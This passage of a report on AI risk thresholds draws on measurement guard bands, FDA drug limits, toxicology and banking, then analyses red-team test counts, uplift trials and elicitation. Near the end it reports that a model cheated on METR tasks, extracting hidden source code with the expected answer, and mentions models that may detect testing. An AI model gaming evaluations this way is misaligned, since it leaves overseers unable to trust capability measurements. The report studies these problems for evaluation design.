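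$$r = \frac{C_{\text{new}} - C_{\text{old}}}{t_{\text{new}} - t_{\text{old}}}$$

The factor of five comes from OpenAI's policy, which refers to a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. Three months at five times the normal rate produce 15 months of progress, or 12 more than usual. Anthropic's threshold, a year at double the rate, also produces 12 extra months.

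Anthropic's best score rose from 145 with Claude Opus 4.5 to 161 with Mythos Preview 134 days later, a rate of 43.6 points a year. The earlier trend was 16.4 points a year, so progress was about 2.7 times the trend, below the proposed threshold of five times. But the two companies' thresholds are equivalent only over those periods. A developer that kept up three times the trend for years would meet Anthropic's test for the speed of progress without ever reaching five times the trend. The proposal is a minimum lenient enough that every company should find it easy to accept, so it would catch only a very abrupt acceleration.

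### Giving defenders a head start

The cyber calculation treats every use of a model as a possible attack and sets the benefit to defenders at zero. But a model that can help a criminal find a software flaw can also help the software's maker find it. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) studies how a developer could use this defensive benefit by releasing a model in stages.

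One paper treats the release of a new AI model as a game between an AI developer, a defender and an attacker. The developer moves first. It can give the defender the model a chosen number of weeks before everyone else, release it to both sides immediately, or withhold it from both. The defender and attacker then race to deal with the same software flaws, each attempting one step a week. The defender has to find a flaw, write a patch, test it and ship it, and users then take about nine weeks to install it. The attacker only has to find the flaw and build an exploit, or work backwards from the patch once it is out. The developer wants to limit the damage but loses money for every week of delay.

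The study estimates the weekly chance of success at each step for successive models. Leaving aside attacks that work backwards from a patch, these chances give the following average times for a single flaw:

| Who has Mythos Preview | Attacker has a working exploit | Defender ships a patch |
|---|---|---|
| Neither (both use Claude Opus 4.6) | 11.7 weeks | 13.2 weeks |
| Both | 7.1 weeks | 10.2 weeks |
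| Defender only | 11.7 weeks | 10.2 weeks |

The defender benefits from having a better model than the attacker. Giving the better model only to the defender puts the defender ahead, but giving it to both sides doubles the attacker's lead, from about a week and a half to three weeks. In the full game, attacks rise from 0.27 to 0.34 per week as both sides move from GPT-4o, a 2024 model, to Mythos Preview, while the defender's losses hardly change.

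With two flaws, the best head start for the step from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview is 24 weeks, which lowers the frequency of attacks from 0.34 to 0.27. With one flaw, the best head start is 12 weeks. Landolt and colleagues also varied the estimated success rates at random and found that some head start was the best choice in 80% to 95% of cases, depending on the pair of models.

The number of weeks deserves little weight because the success rates came from five experts simulated by GPT-5.1, and the best head start depends on a penalty for delay that the researchers had to choose. The game assumes that no attacker gets the new model early and that no rival developer releases an equally good one, so it is unsurprising that a head start helps. The more informative result is that equal access can leave defenders no better off even though their tools have improved.

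Some practical evidence supports the idea. Mozilla, one of the partners with early access to Mythos Preview, reportedly found and fixed 271 flaws in Firefox before the model's public release. That was about ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6.

### Choosing a limit and the dispute over costs and benefits

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* recommends using limits on harm to help set capability thresholds, but not as the sole basis for release decisions. A developer that exceeds such a limit might only have to notify its board or a regulator, or run more tests.

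The main advantage of this arrangement is that it measures different risks in a common unit. A company that sets its cyber and biological thresholds separately may unknowingly accept far more expected harm from one than from the other. Comparing them is hard in practice, since the estimate in the cyber calculation was too coarse to set even one threshold.

Other industries offer limited guidance on how strict the limit should be. For accidents that kill 1,000 people, regulators accept yearly probabilities ranging from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion. Maritime regulators used airline revenues as a measure of benefit to work out how much benefit justifies the risk of a death. Koessler and colleagues doubt that this would work for AI, because revenue may not reflect benefits such as scientific discoveries.

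The limit also depends on how many dangers it covers. US rocket launch regulators once set a separate limit of 30 in a million for each of debris, toxic gas and blast, but later replaced these with one limit of 100 in a million for all three combined. By the same logic, a limit for AI-assisted cyberattacks alone should be stricter than one for all misuse of AI.

Ziosi and colleagues describe a 2025 proposal by Raman and colleagues to set intolerable-risk thresholds for deception, discrimination and socioeconomic harm as well as weapons. Critics reply that rights violations are hard to express as a likelihood and a severity. Ziosi and colleagues similarly consider cost-benefit analysis poorly suited to AI because it handles deep uncertainty and unquantifiable harms badly. Expressing a risk as a single number can also obscure how little is known about it.

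One alternative they mention is robust decision making, which planners use for climate and disaster risks. Planners look for an option that performs acceptably across many plausible futures, rather than the one that is best on average. In the invented example at the start of this section, safeguards would have to leave no more than about 3% of the harm to keep it under $100 million across the whole range of the other inputs. Using the central estimate, no safeguards would be required. The robust answer is safer, but it may require costly safeguards against a very unlikely combination of values.

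The objection to cost-benefit analysis is strongest for harms that have no agreed unit or no record of past cases, such as discrimination or the loss of control over AI. It is weaker for cybercrime, where much of the damage is financial. The trade-off remains even if nobody puts a value on the harm. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* points out that companies already make this trade-off implicitly whenever they release a model.

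### Proposals for shared limits

In late 2026 the leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic both called for common rules. OpenAI had argued in September that governments should set "shared safety bars" for when to slow or stop development, and that the United States needs mandatory, capability-based rules. In November its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a more specific measure (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*).

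Pachocki's measure is perplexity, which is lower the better a model predicts text. He expects new "transformative capabilities" when the logarithm of perplexity falls to about 0.68–0.70, though he does not know what they will be. Developers would agree on a limit based on perplexity and other measurements, and would not cross it until they had reached a stated milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. One such milestone would be a successor to today's method of monitoring the reasoning that models write out.

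Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, objects that companies divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total error of 900 units, but one divides it into 1,300 tokens and the other into 1,800. Their errors per token are 0.69 and 0.50, so the second model would seem far more advanced. Dividing by the number of characters instead would solve this problem. A larger problem is that perplexity is even further from harm than a capability score, because it doesn't show which abilities a model has gained.

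On 30 November, OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, called for limits on "how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people" in *People must remain in control of the future*, which sets out the company's position. Developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate at each threshold before going further, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). The first check would concern how well people can monitor a model, but OpenAI did not specify the threshold or what a developer would have to do to pass.

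In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposes five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators who work inside companies with employee-like access, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement (AI building its own successors without people), and pacing the frontier of AI. He thinks a complete pause is neither feasible nor desirable, but that development must be slow enough to be safe.

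The last two principles concern how fast AI improves, so a law based on them would need an agreed way to measure that speed. One candidate is the rule Anterola and colleagues suggest for automated research, which would have permitted the jump from Opus 4.5 to Mythos Preview.

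## Allowing for measurement error near the threshold

A developer whose models improve at a measured 2.7 times the earlier trend is clearly below a limit of five times that trend, even if the measurement is somewhat off. If the measured rate is 4.9 times the trend, a small error could mean that the true rate is above the limit. For any threshold, a measurement error changes the decision only if it moves the reading across the threshold.

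Suppose the legal limit for a pollutant is 100 and readings have a standard error of 8. Readings scatter around the true value in a bell-shaped pattern, with about two-thirds of them within 8 units of it. If an inspector passes every reading up to 100, a sample with a true value of 80 passes 99% of the time, one at 100 passes half the time, and one at 120 passes 1% of the time. Nearly all mistakes involve samples with true values within about two standard errors of the limit, here between 84 and 116.

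### Guard bands

The inspector can move the cutoff. A guard band is a margin between the legal limit and the stricter value used for acceptance, sized to the measurement error. An international guide for testing laboratories, OIML's *Evaluation of measurement data* (2012), gives the multipliers. To keep the chance of passing a sample exactly at the limit to 5%, the margin must be 1.64 standard errors:

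$$100 - 1.64 \times 8 \approx 87$$

The guard band greatly reduces false negatives, but it also fails many legal samples:

| True value | Chance of passing, cutoff at 100 | Chance of passing, cutoff at 87 |
|---|---|---|
| 70 | Over 99% | 98% |
| 80 | 99% | 81% |
| 90 | 89% | 35% |
| 100 | 50% | 5% |
| 110 | 11% | 0.2% |

A factory that wants to pass reliably has to keep its true level near 70, well below what the law requires. OIML illustrates the trade-off with a maker of precision resistors. Of every 100 resistors, 90 meet the specification. With a narrow guard band, inspection rejects 9 of the 10 bad ones and 7 of the 90 good ones. The share of bad resistors among those shipped falls from 10% to about 1%, but nearly half of the rejected resistors meet the specification.

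The loss ratio can determine the width of the band. If passing an illegal sample is 19 times as bad as failing a legal one, the inspector should fail any sample with more than a 5% chance of being over the limit. When the reading is the only information available, this again gives a cutoff of 87. A loss ratio of 99 lowers the acceptable chance to 1% and the cutoff to about 81. If the inspector also knows that most factories are far below the limit, a reading of 90 is less worrying, so the cutoff can be higher.

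When a false positive is the worse error, the guard band belongs on the other side of the limit. OIML considers a police radar with a standard error of 2% on a road with a 100 km/h limit. To be 99.9% sure that a driver was speeding, the police should issue tickets only for readings of 107 km/h or more, so most drivers doing 104 would not get one. By the same reasoning as before, this treats a wrongful ticket as about 1,000 times as bad as letting a speeder go.

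The size of the error may also be uncertain. In another example, a laboratory tests farm animals for nandrolone, a steroid that farmers are banned from using to promote growth but that some animals produce naturally. The limit is 2.00 micrograms per litre. Because the laboratory estimates its standard error of 0.20 from only ten test samples, it uses a multiplier of 1.83 instead of 1.64 and treats results of 2.37 or more as suspect.

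### Confidence bounds and the burden of proof

In a clinical trial, the size of the error depends mostly on how many patients have the outcome of interest. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) took this into account in 2008, when it set limits on the cardiovascular risk of new drugs for type 2 diabetes.

The FDA approved diabetes drugs for lowering blood sugar. In 2007 an analysis of 42 trials suggested that one of them, rosiglitazone, raised the risk of a heart attack by 43%. Companies' trials before approval were too small to detect or rule out such a risk. For example, the original trials of another drug, alogliptin, recorded only 18 cardiovascular events (FDA 2018).

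The hazard ratio is the rate of events on the drug divided by the rate in the comparison group. For two groups of equal size with $D$ events in total, the upper end of its 95% confidence interval is roughly

$$\text{upper bound} = \text{estimated ratio} \times e^{3.92/\sqrt{D}}$$

With 18 events and an estimated ratio of exactly 1, the upper bound is about 2.5, so the data would be compatible with a drug that more than doubled the risk.

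Under FDA's *Diabetes Mellitus* (2008), a company had to show before approval that the upper bound was below 1.8. If it was between 1.3 and 1.8, the company generally had to run another trial after approval to show that it was below 1.3. This let patients have a promising drug sooner while the company collected the rest of the evidence.

The FDA's limits moved the burden of proof to the company. An ordinary statistical test flags a drug only when the data show harm, so a drug with little data is unlikely to be flagged. Suppose a small trial has 40 events, split evenly between the drug and a placebo. The 95% confidence interval for the relative risk runs from about 0.54 to 1.86. An ordinary test finds no significant increase in risk, but the drug fails the FDA's first limit because the trial hasn't ruled out a large increase.

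Slides from an FDA meeting, Chong (2018), in *Introductory Remarks*, show how much evidence each limit required. The numbers of events give a harmless drug a 90% chance of passing:

| Upper bound must be below | Events needed | Highest estimated ratio that still passes | Patient-years, if 3% of patients have an event each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | 122 | 1.26 | 4,067 |
| 1.5 | 256 | 1.17 | 8,533 |
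| 1.3 | 611 | 1.11 | 20,367 |
| 1.1 | 4,627 | 1.04 | 154,233 |

The gap between 1.3 and 1.11 works as a guard band that narrows as events accumulate. Excluding a 10% increase in risk takes almost eight times as many events as excluding a 30% increase, which is a practical reason to tolerate the larger figure. Even with 611 events, one harmless drug in ten would fail.

A test that checks only the upper bound can also pass a harmful drug. The FDA warned that an estimated ratio of 1.5 would not be reassuring even if the upper bound was below 1.8. In that case the lower bound would be about 1.25, so the trial would have shown that the drug was harmful.

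None of the trials that the FDA presented to its advisers in October 2018 found an increase in the outcomes that the limit covered, mainly heart attacks, strokes and cardiovascular deaths. The highest upper bound was 1.17, for lixisenatide. Several drugs reduced the risk. But some trials found other harms, as figures from Chong and, for amputations, from the Duke Clinical Research Institute (DCRI (2020)) show:

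| Drug | Heart attack, stroke or cardiovascular death | Another harm found in the trial |
|---|---|---|
| Saxagliptin | 1.00 (0.89–1.12) | Hospital admission for heart failure: 1.27 (1.07–1.51) |
| Semaglutide | 0.74 (0.58–0.95) | Diabetic eye disease: 1.76 (1.11–2.78) |
| Canagliflozin | 0.86 (0.75–0.97) | Amputation: 1.97 (1.41–2.75) |

All three drugs would have failed a limit of 1.3 on the harm in the last column. The guidance had no such limit, but the large trials it required are probably why anyone noticed these harms. Saxagliptin's main trial recorded 1,222 cardiovascular events, compared with 40 in the studies before approval.

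The advisers voted 10 to 9 to keep requiring evidence against cardiovascular risk for every new diabetes drug, according to FDA's *Summary Minutes of the Endocrinologic and Metabolic Drugs Advisory Committee Meeting* (2019). Many preferred a single limit before approval, such as 1.5. In March 2020, the FDA instead withdrew the guidance because no trial had found an increased risk of the events in question and some had found a reduced one, according to the notice in the Federal Register (2020). By then, researchers had also refuted the original alarm about rosiglitazone, as *Narrative review of data supporting alternate first-line therapies over metformin* recounts.

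The FDA's 2020 draft replacement, *Type 2 Diabetes Mellitus*, sets a minimum amount of patient exposure to a drug but no general limit on the hazard ratio. Late-stage trials should provide at least 4,000 patient-years of exposure and include at least 600 patients with cardiovascular disease. The FDA can still require a company to rule out a particular risk if there is reason for concern.

A run of reassuring results is a good reason to spend less on looking for the same harm, since the base rate of harmful drugs now seems lower. It is weaker evidence about drugs that work in a new way. The new minimum is also too small to rule out a 30% increase in risk. Even with an equally large comparison group, it would provide 8,000 patient-years, while the requirement is about 20,000 according to the FDA's table.

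### Safety factors and benchmark doses

Toxicologists face a larger gap between what they measure and what they want to know, because they often have to set a limit for people using studies of rats. This limit, called a reference dose, is an amount that a person could take in every day for life without appreciable risk.

The older method starts from the highest dose at which a study found no significant harm. Suppose that dose is 20 milligrams per kilogram of body weight per day. Regulators typically divide it by 10 because people may be more sensitive than rats, and by another 10 because some people are more sensitive than others:

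$$\frac{20}{10 \times 10} = 0.2 \text{ milligrams per kilogram per day}$$

For an adult weighing 70 kilograms, the reference dose is 14 milligrams a day. Regulators may add further factors, for instance if every dose in the study caused harm or if the study was short. These factors are mostly conventions, unlike a guard band calculated from a known standard error. If people were no more sensitive than rats, the first factor of 10 would make the limit ten times stricter than necessary, which might lead to the loss of a useful pesticide or an expensive clean-up.

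The starting dose has a different weakness, because a poor study can produce a more lenient limit. Suppose the chemical makes 13% of rats ill at a dose of 20, and untreated rats never fall ill. With ten rats in each group, at least four treated rats would have to fall ill for the difference to be significant at the usual 5% level in a one-sided test. The study would miss the effect about 97% of the time, and regulators would then treat 20 as a dose without observed harm.

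The benchmark dose was designed to correct this. Researchers fit a curve to the results at all doses and find the dose that causes a chosen amount of harm, often an added risk of 10%. They then use the lower confidence bound on that dose. Suppose the curve for the same chemical is

$$\text{added risk} = 1 - e^{-kd}$$

where $d$ is the dose and the best estimate of $k$ is 0.007. The added risk reaches 10% when $kd$ is about 0.105, so the benchmark dose is 0.105/0.007, or 15. In a large study, the upper confidence bound on $k$ might be 0.0105, which gives a lower bound of 10 on the dose and a reference dose of 0.1. In a small study, the bound on $k$ might be 0.021, and the reference dose would then be 0.05.

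A company that runs a small study now gets a stricter limit instead of a looser one. The FDA changed the burden of proof in the same way for diabetes drugs. The factors of 10 are still needed, because a larger study of rats doesn't measure how people differ from rats.

### Choosing the error rates in advance

People can also decide before collecting any data how much error they will accept. The EPA's planning method for environmental studies requires this. According to the EPA's *Guidance for the Data Quality Objectives Process*, the tolerable levels of error then determine the quantity and quality of data a study needs.

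In one example from EPA (2006), an incinerator produces ash that may contain cadmium, a toxic metal. For each container of ash, the plant manager must choose between an ordinary landfill and a much more expensive one for hazardous waste. The company wants to spend less than $2,500 on sampling.

The planners define a "gray region" next to the limit, where they accept a high chance of error because distinguishing such cases would cost more than the mistakes do. With invented numbers, suppose the limit is 1 milligram of cadmium per litre of liquid that leaches from the ash, and the gray region runs from 0.8 to 1. The planners accept a 5% chance of sending a container at 1 to the ordinary landfill, and a 20% chance of sending one at 0.8 to the expensive landfill. If individual samples have a standard deviation of 0.3, the number of samples required is

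$$n = \frac{(1.64 + 0.84)^2 \times 0.3^2}{0.2^2} \approx 14$$

Here 1.64 and 0.84 correspond to the error rates of 5% and 20%, and 0.2 is the width of the gray region. The average of 14 samples has a standard error of 0.08, so the plant should use the ordinary landfill only if the average is below about 0.87. This is the same guard band as in the pollutant example, but here the planners set the standard error by choosing how many samples to take.

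At $150 per sample, testing a container would cost $2,100. Halving the gray region would raise the number of samples to 56 and the cost to $8,400. The planners could instead accept mistakes inside the region, where a container at 0.9 would go to the expensive landfill about two-thirds of the time. Setting these numbers beforehand also prevents a manager from raising the acceptable error rate after an unwelcome result.

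### Repetition and averaging

Averaging independent readings reduces random error, but with diminishing returns. The standard error falls with the square root of the number of readings, so four readings halve it and sixteen reduce it to a quarter. In the pollutant example, averaging four readings would let the inspector raise the cutoff from 87 to 93.

Doctors repeat blood-pressure measurements for this reason, usually on more than one day. For diabetes, they generally require two abnormal blood-sugar results before making the diagnosis, unless the patient has clear symptoms and a very high result. Averaging and confirmation have different effects, as an invented example shows. Suppose the cutoff for high blood pressure is 140 and a patient's readings vary with a standard deviation of 8:

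| Rule | Patient with a true average of 134 is wrongly diagnosed | Patient with a true average of 146 is missed |
|---|---|---|
| One reading | 23% | 23% |
| Average of two readings | 14% | 14% |
| Average of four readings | 7% | 7% |
| Two readings, both at least 140 | 5% | 40% |

Averaging repeated readings reduces both false positives and false negatives. Requiring two high readings reduces false positives much more, but it misses a sick patient if either reading is low. That makes sense for a slow disease if the patient will be tested again next year, but not for a danger that has to be caught the first time.

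Averaging over a long period also delays the response to real changes. The American ozone standard takes the fourth-highest daily value in each year and averages it over three years, so that compliance doesn't depend on one hot summer. The result may not exceed 70 parts per billion. A city whose yearly values rise from 66 to 68 to 75 still complies, because its average is just under 70. The delay also affects cities where the air is improving. Yearly values of 78, 70 and 66 average about 71, so a city with those values doesn't comply.

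### Margins of conservatism in banking

Banks cannot rerun a year to see how much the number of defaults would vary. If a bank uses its own default estimates to calculate how much capital it needs, the Basel rules require it to add a margin of conservatism to those estimates. The margin should be larger when the data or methods are worse.

Suppose 20 of 1,000 similar borrowers defaulted in a year. The estimated default rate is 2%, with a standard error of

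$$\sqrt{\frac{0.02 \times 0.98}{1{,}000}} \approx 0.44\%$$

Adding 1.64 standard errors gives about 2.7%. A bank with 200 defaults among 10,000 borrowers could use 2.2%. The margin therefore lets the bank with more data hold less capital against otherwise identical loans.

This calculation treats each borrower as independent, but a recession makes many of them default together. If all the data come from good years, even a million borrowers would give too low an estimate. European rules therefore require banks to allow for statistical error, for known flaws in their data and methods, and for changes, such as looser lending standards, that make past borrowers a poor guide to future ones.

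The margin protects depositors against a bank that holds too little capital, but it can cause unnecessary refusals if the bank also uses the inflated estimate to decide on loans. Raising 2% to 2.7% is an increase of about 35%. The same increase would raise a borrower's estimated chance of default from 8% to 10.8%, and the lender with a break-even point of 10% would turn down a profitable loan. The bank should therefore keep its best estimate separate from the cautious one.

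### Bias and the limits of repetition

Averaging repeated measurements does not remove a bias. If a scale always reads half a kilogram too low, the average of its readings will also be half a kilogram too low. Repetition can even make the decision worse, because an inspector who believes the measurement has become more precise will narrow the guard band.

Suppose the instrument in the pollutant example reads 5 units too low and nobody knows. The inspector adjusts the cutoff to the number of readings so that a sample exactly at the limit should pass 5% of the time:

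| Readings averaged | Standard error | Cutoff | Actual chance of passing a sample at the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 87 | About 15% |
| 4 | 4 | 93 | 35% |
| 16 | 2 | 97 | 80% |
| 64 | 1 | 98 | Over 99% |

The OIML guide assumes that laboratories have corrected every significant bias they know of. They can check for bias by measuring a sample whose true value is known. Blood pressure often rises in a clinic because patients are nervous, so doctors compare clinic readings with readings taken at home. Bias is harder to find without a trustworthy reference, as with an AI capability test that may not show a model's full ability.

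Statistical models can have biases that a confidence interval doesn't capture. Pate, Emsley and colleagues (2019) studied this in *The uncertainty with using risk prediction models for individual decision making*, using the health records of about 3.9 million English patients. At the time, English guidelines recommended considering a statin for people whose ten-year cardiovascular risk was at least 10% according to QRISK2.

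The researchers first built a model with the same risk factors as QRISK2, then added information step by step. They followed what happened to women whose risk was 9–10% in the first model:

| Information added | Range covering 95% of these women |
|---|---|
| None (average confidence interval of the first model) | 9.1–9.9% |
| Risk factors from QRISK3, such as migraine and severe mental illness | 8.0–13.5% |
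| Further factors, such as alcohol abuse and number of prescriptions | 7.7–16.1% |
| Calendar year | 4.9–15.0% |
| Region of England | 4.6–15.5% |
| A better method of filling in missing measurements | 4.4–16.3% |

The confidence interval is narrow because the model uses data from so many patients. It covers random error in the average risk of women with the same recorded characteristics, but not how the estimate would change if the model used different characteristics. The usual measure of how well a model ranks patients by risk hardly changed, rising from 0.86 for the first model to 0.87 for the last. It had also barely differed between QRISK2 and NICE Framingham.

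As with other errors, the disagreement mattered most near the threshold. Among women with a risk of 10–11% in the first model, 57% fell below 10% in the last one, compared with only 17% of those who started at 14–15%.

Part of this disagreement comes from differences in information rather than error. A group of women with an average risk of 9.5% can include some at 5% and others at 15%, and a model with more information can distinguish between them. Both models may then be well calibrated. The effect of the calendar year, however, reveals a bias in the first model. Cardiovascular disease was becoming about 4% less common each year, and the model did not account for this. After ten years, a patient with a stated risk of 12% would have a true risk of about 8%.

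Pate and colleagues estimated that, in England in 2016, the first model put 6.7 million people at or above the 10% threshold, and the last model would have moved 3.8 million of them, or 57%, below it. More data from the same years would not have corrected this. Rising statin use may explain the trend, in which case withdrawing the drugs could bring the risk back. But the rate fell even faster among people already on statins, by about 6% a year, which suggests that other causes contributed.

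The study can't establish which model is right for a particular woman, and none of the models includes information on diet and exercise. But some of the uncertainty is easy to reduce. Fewer than 40% of the patients had a recorded cholesterol ratio, and when it is missing, the QRISK calculator fills in an average for people of the same age, sex and ethnicity. A doctor can order a blood test instead, and the result is most likely to change the decision for a patient whose estimated risk is close to 10%.

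## What a dangerous-capability test can establish

Four errors can make a test score a poor guide to whether a model is dangerous, and running more tests corrects only the first. The score may be off by chance because the developer ran too few tests. The testers may have failed to bring out the model's full ability, a problem known as weak elicitation. The test may be too easy to tell strong models apart. And the tasks may differ from what a person would have to do to cause real harm.

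### How many clean results are enough

In a red-team evaluation, testers try to provoke harmful answers from a model, and developers often cite the absence of such answers as evidence of safety. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) calculates how strong that evidence is.

Suppose a dangerous model would give harmful answers to a share $p$ of the test prompts. The chance that it gives none in $n$ independent tests is $(1-p)^n$. A simple rule is to keep testing until this chance is at most 1%:

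$$(1-p)^n \le 0.01$$

If $p$ is 1 in 100, this takes 459 tests. Kaur requires 915. The simple rule is enough if an acceptable model never gives a harmful answer, but Kaur assumes that it does so half as often as the dangerous model. Such a model has only about a 10% chance of giving no harmful answers in 459 tests, while the dangerous model has a 1% chance. A clean result is then 10 times as likely from the acceptable model as from the dangerous one, instead of the 100 times it would be if the acceptable model always passed.

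Kaur needs the factor of 100 because of the costs of error. In this example, releasing a dangerous model is 100 times as bad as delaying an acceptable one, and before testing the model is equally likely to be either. By the same reasoning as for the treatment threshold, the developer should release the model only if the odds that it is dangerous are at most 1 to 100. The required number of clean tests follows from

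$$\left(\frac{1-p}{1-p/2}\right)^n \le \frac{1}{100}$$

| Rate of harmful answers from a dangerous model | Tests needed if an acceptable model never gives them | Tests needed if an acceptable model gives them half as often |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 459 | 915 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 4,603 | 9,204 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 46,050 | 92,097 |

Halving the difference between the two models roughly doubles the number of tests needed to tell them apart. If an acceptable model gave harmful answers a tenth as often as a dangerous one, 509 tests would be enough in the first row. A developer therefore has to decide what counts as acceptable before it can calculate how many tests it needs.

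Even 915 tests is a minimum, because it assumes that no harmful answer appears. A model that gives a harmful answer in one of every 200 tests on average has only about a 1% chance of getting through 915 tests without one. Each harmful answer takes another 138 clean ones to offset, so showing that this model is acceptable would take about 3,000 tests on average. For the bottom row of the table, the average would be about 300,000.

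The largest of eight public test sets that Kaur reviewed has 2,100 prompts. That is enough to test for a harmful-answer rate of 1 in 100 but far too few to test for 1 in 10,000. The lower rate still matters if attackers can automate their attempts, since someone who submits 10,000 prompts to a model with that rate has a 63% chance of getting at least one harmful answer. A developer with 2,100 clean results can report an upper confidence bound of about 1 in 700 on the rate, which is more informative than saying that it found no harmful answers.

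These calculations also assume that the prompts are independent. Many test sets contain variations on a few templates, and a model that refuses one variation will probably refuse the others. With 25 prompts per template and a modest correlation of 0.1 between answers within a template, 915 prompts provide about as much information as 270 independent ones.

Repeating a task has the same weakness. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes more than 100 software tasks, each of which METR runs six times. Of the tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. For about two-thirds of these tasks, the last five runs therefore added almost no information to the first.

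Sampling error is nevertheless the easiest of the four errors to handle. A developer can calculate its size, allow for it with a guard band or an upper bound, as laboratories and drug regulators do, and reduce it by adding new tasks.

### An uplift trial that fits several conclusions

Uplift trials sample people, who are much more expensive to test than prompts. In the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, which had 153 participants, AI multiplied novices' chance of completing the core sequence by an estimated 0.79 (95% interval 0.24 to 2.62).

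Suppose a developer's threshold is a doubling of novices' chance of success. This figure is illustrative, though Anthropic has used a factor of 2 as a warning level for scores on written plans. The trial's interval includes both 1.5 and 2, so the trial neither establishes nor rules out an increase by either factor, but it does rule out a tripling. Given this result, a developer that adds safeguards only after proof of a doubling would add none, while one that adds them unless it can rule out a doubling would have to act.

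Hong and colleagues also combined the results of all five laboratory tasks in a statistical model. They estimate that AI multiplies the chance of success on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The lower end is higher than before but the upper end is the same, so this analysis can't rule out a doubling either. It is also weaker evidence than the comparison they had planned, because they chose it after seeing how few participants had finished.

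The interval is wide because so few people succeeded. The researchers planned the trial assuming success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. Only 6.6% succeeded without AI, and at that rate the trial had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. If AI had no effect, a trial would need roughly 620 people in each group, about eight times as many as this one had, for a 90% chance of ruling out a doubling.

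Researchers can get more precise results from easier tasks. In the trial, 69% of participants with AI succeeded at growing human cells, compared with 55% of those without, and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. But growing cells is only one step towards making a virus, so the more precise result is less relevant to whether AI helps people make one.

*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) argues that researchers should choose the threshold before running a trial. The team, mostly from Amazon, asked people with little relevant training to plan chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks on paper. Some used only public tools such as a search engine, some used an AI model from the start, and some wrote a plan without the model and then revised it with the model's help. This design separates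 the model's help with writing a new plan from its help with improving an existing one. Experts then scored the plans without knowing which group had written each one.

Gupta and colleagues confirmed material uplift only for radiological weapons. They count uplift as material if it is both statistically significant and large enough to matter. Choosing these criteria in advance prevents a developer from reinterpreting an unwelcome result, but requiring significance puts the burden of proof on showing danger. The lack of confirmed uplift for biological weapons therefore doesn't show that uplift is below a threshold. Showing that would require an upper confidence bound below the threshold, as the FDA once required for diabetes drugs.

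Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial of how well Beam and Kimi K3, a Chinese model, helped novices plan the reconstruction of a virus. Reflection used the trial as one input in assessing how much risk Beam's November 2026 release would add. The company acknowledges that the result was not statistically significant and that nobody tested the plans in a laboratory. Yet it cites the small sample and a large outlier to conclude that neither model gives novices material uplift. Both problems make the result less certain in either direction, so they cannot support a finding of no uplift.

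### Weak elicitation

A model may fail a task because it lacks the ability or because the testers didn't bring that ability out. In OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra, for example, counting refusals as correct raised the model's score on unwritten laboratory knowledge from 63% to 90%. Its true score is probably in between, since it might have got some of the refused questions wrong.

Refusals are easier to count than other gaps in elicitation. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) notes that software that lets a model plan and use outside tools can make it more capable. Computing time also affects performance, so OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports how performance changes with the amount of reasoning instead of a single score.

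Users may also get less help from a model than it can give. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, 40% of participants with AI never uploaded an image, although a photograph could have helped a model diagnose a problem with their cells. It is unclear whether better use would have changed the outcome, since participants who used the models more, or uploaded more images, were not significantly more likely to succeed at growing cells.

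Weak elicitation biases the results, so running more tests of the same kind doesn't correct the problem. It also makes a success stronger evidence than a failure. A working exploit that testers can reproduce shows that the model has the ability, but even after 1,000 failures, a more skilled tester might still get the model to produce one.

Kaur recommends checking for this bias with a reference model known to have the dangerous ability. Suppose a team of experts elicits the dangerous behaviour from such a model in 90% of its attempts, and from an acceptable model in 10%. A failure with a new model is then nine times as likely if that model is acceptable as if it is dangerous. Three independent failures would be $9^3 = 729$ times as likely, which is above the factor of 100 in the earlier example.

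Skilled testing can thus provide much more evidence per attempt than a fixed list of prompts. But an expert who tries 100 prompts, each based on the previous answer, has made only one attempt. A high success rate is also uninformative by itself. If the team succeeded with 85% of acceptable models, a failure would be only 1.5 times as likely from an acceptable model as from an unacceptable one, and it would take 12 independent failures to reach a factor of 100.

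Kaur's success rates are illustrative, and few developers publish real ones. The method also assumes that the new model responds to testing in the same way as the reference model. This is less likely to hold if the new model has abilities that need different tools, or if it detects that it is being tested.

### Tests that no longer discriminate

Testers can elicit a model's full ability and still learn little if the test is too easy. METR (2026) tried to estimate the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which is the length of task, measured by the time a human expert would need, at which the model succeeds half the time. METR fits a curve to the model's successes and failures on tasks of different lengths and finds where the curve crosses 50%.

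Sol often cheated. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR had detected no higher rate of cheating in any public model it had tested with the same standard software, and the estimate depended heavily on how it scored these attempts:

| Scoring of attempts with cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5–40 hours |
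| Left out | 71 hours | 13–11,400 hours |
| Successes | Over 270 hours | None reported |

Cheating makes it unclear which attempts reveal real ability. Scoring the attempts in which Sol cheated as failures may underestimate its ability, since it might have solved some of the tasks honestly. If they are scored as successes, Sol gets credit for tasks it didn't do, although skill at exploiting a flawed system can itself be dangerous.

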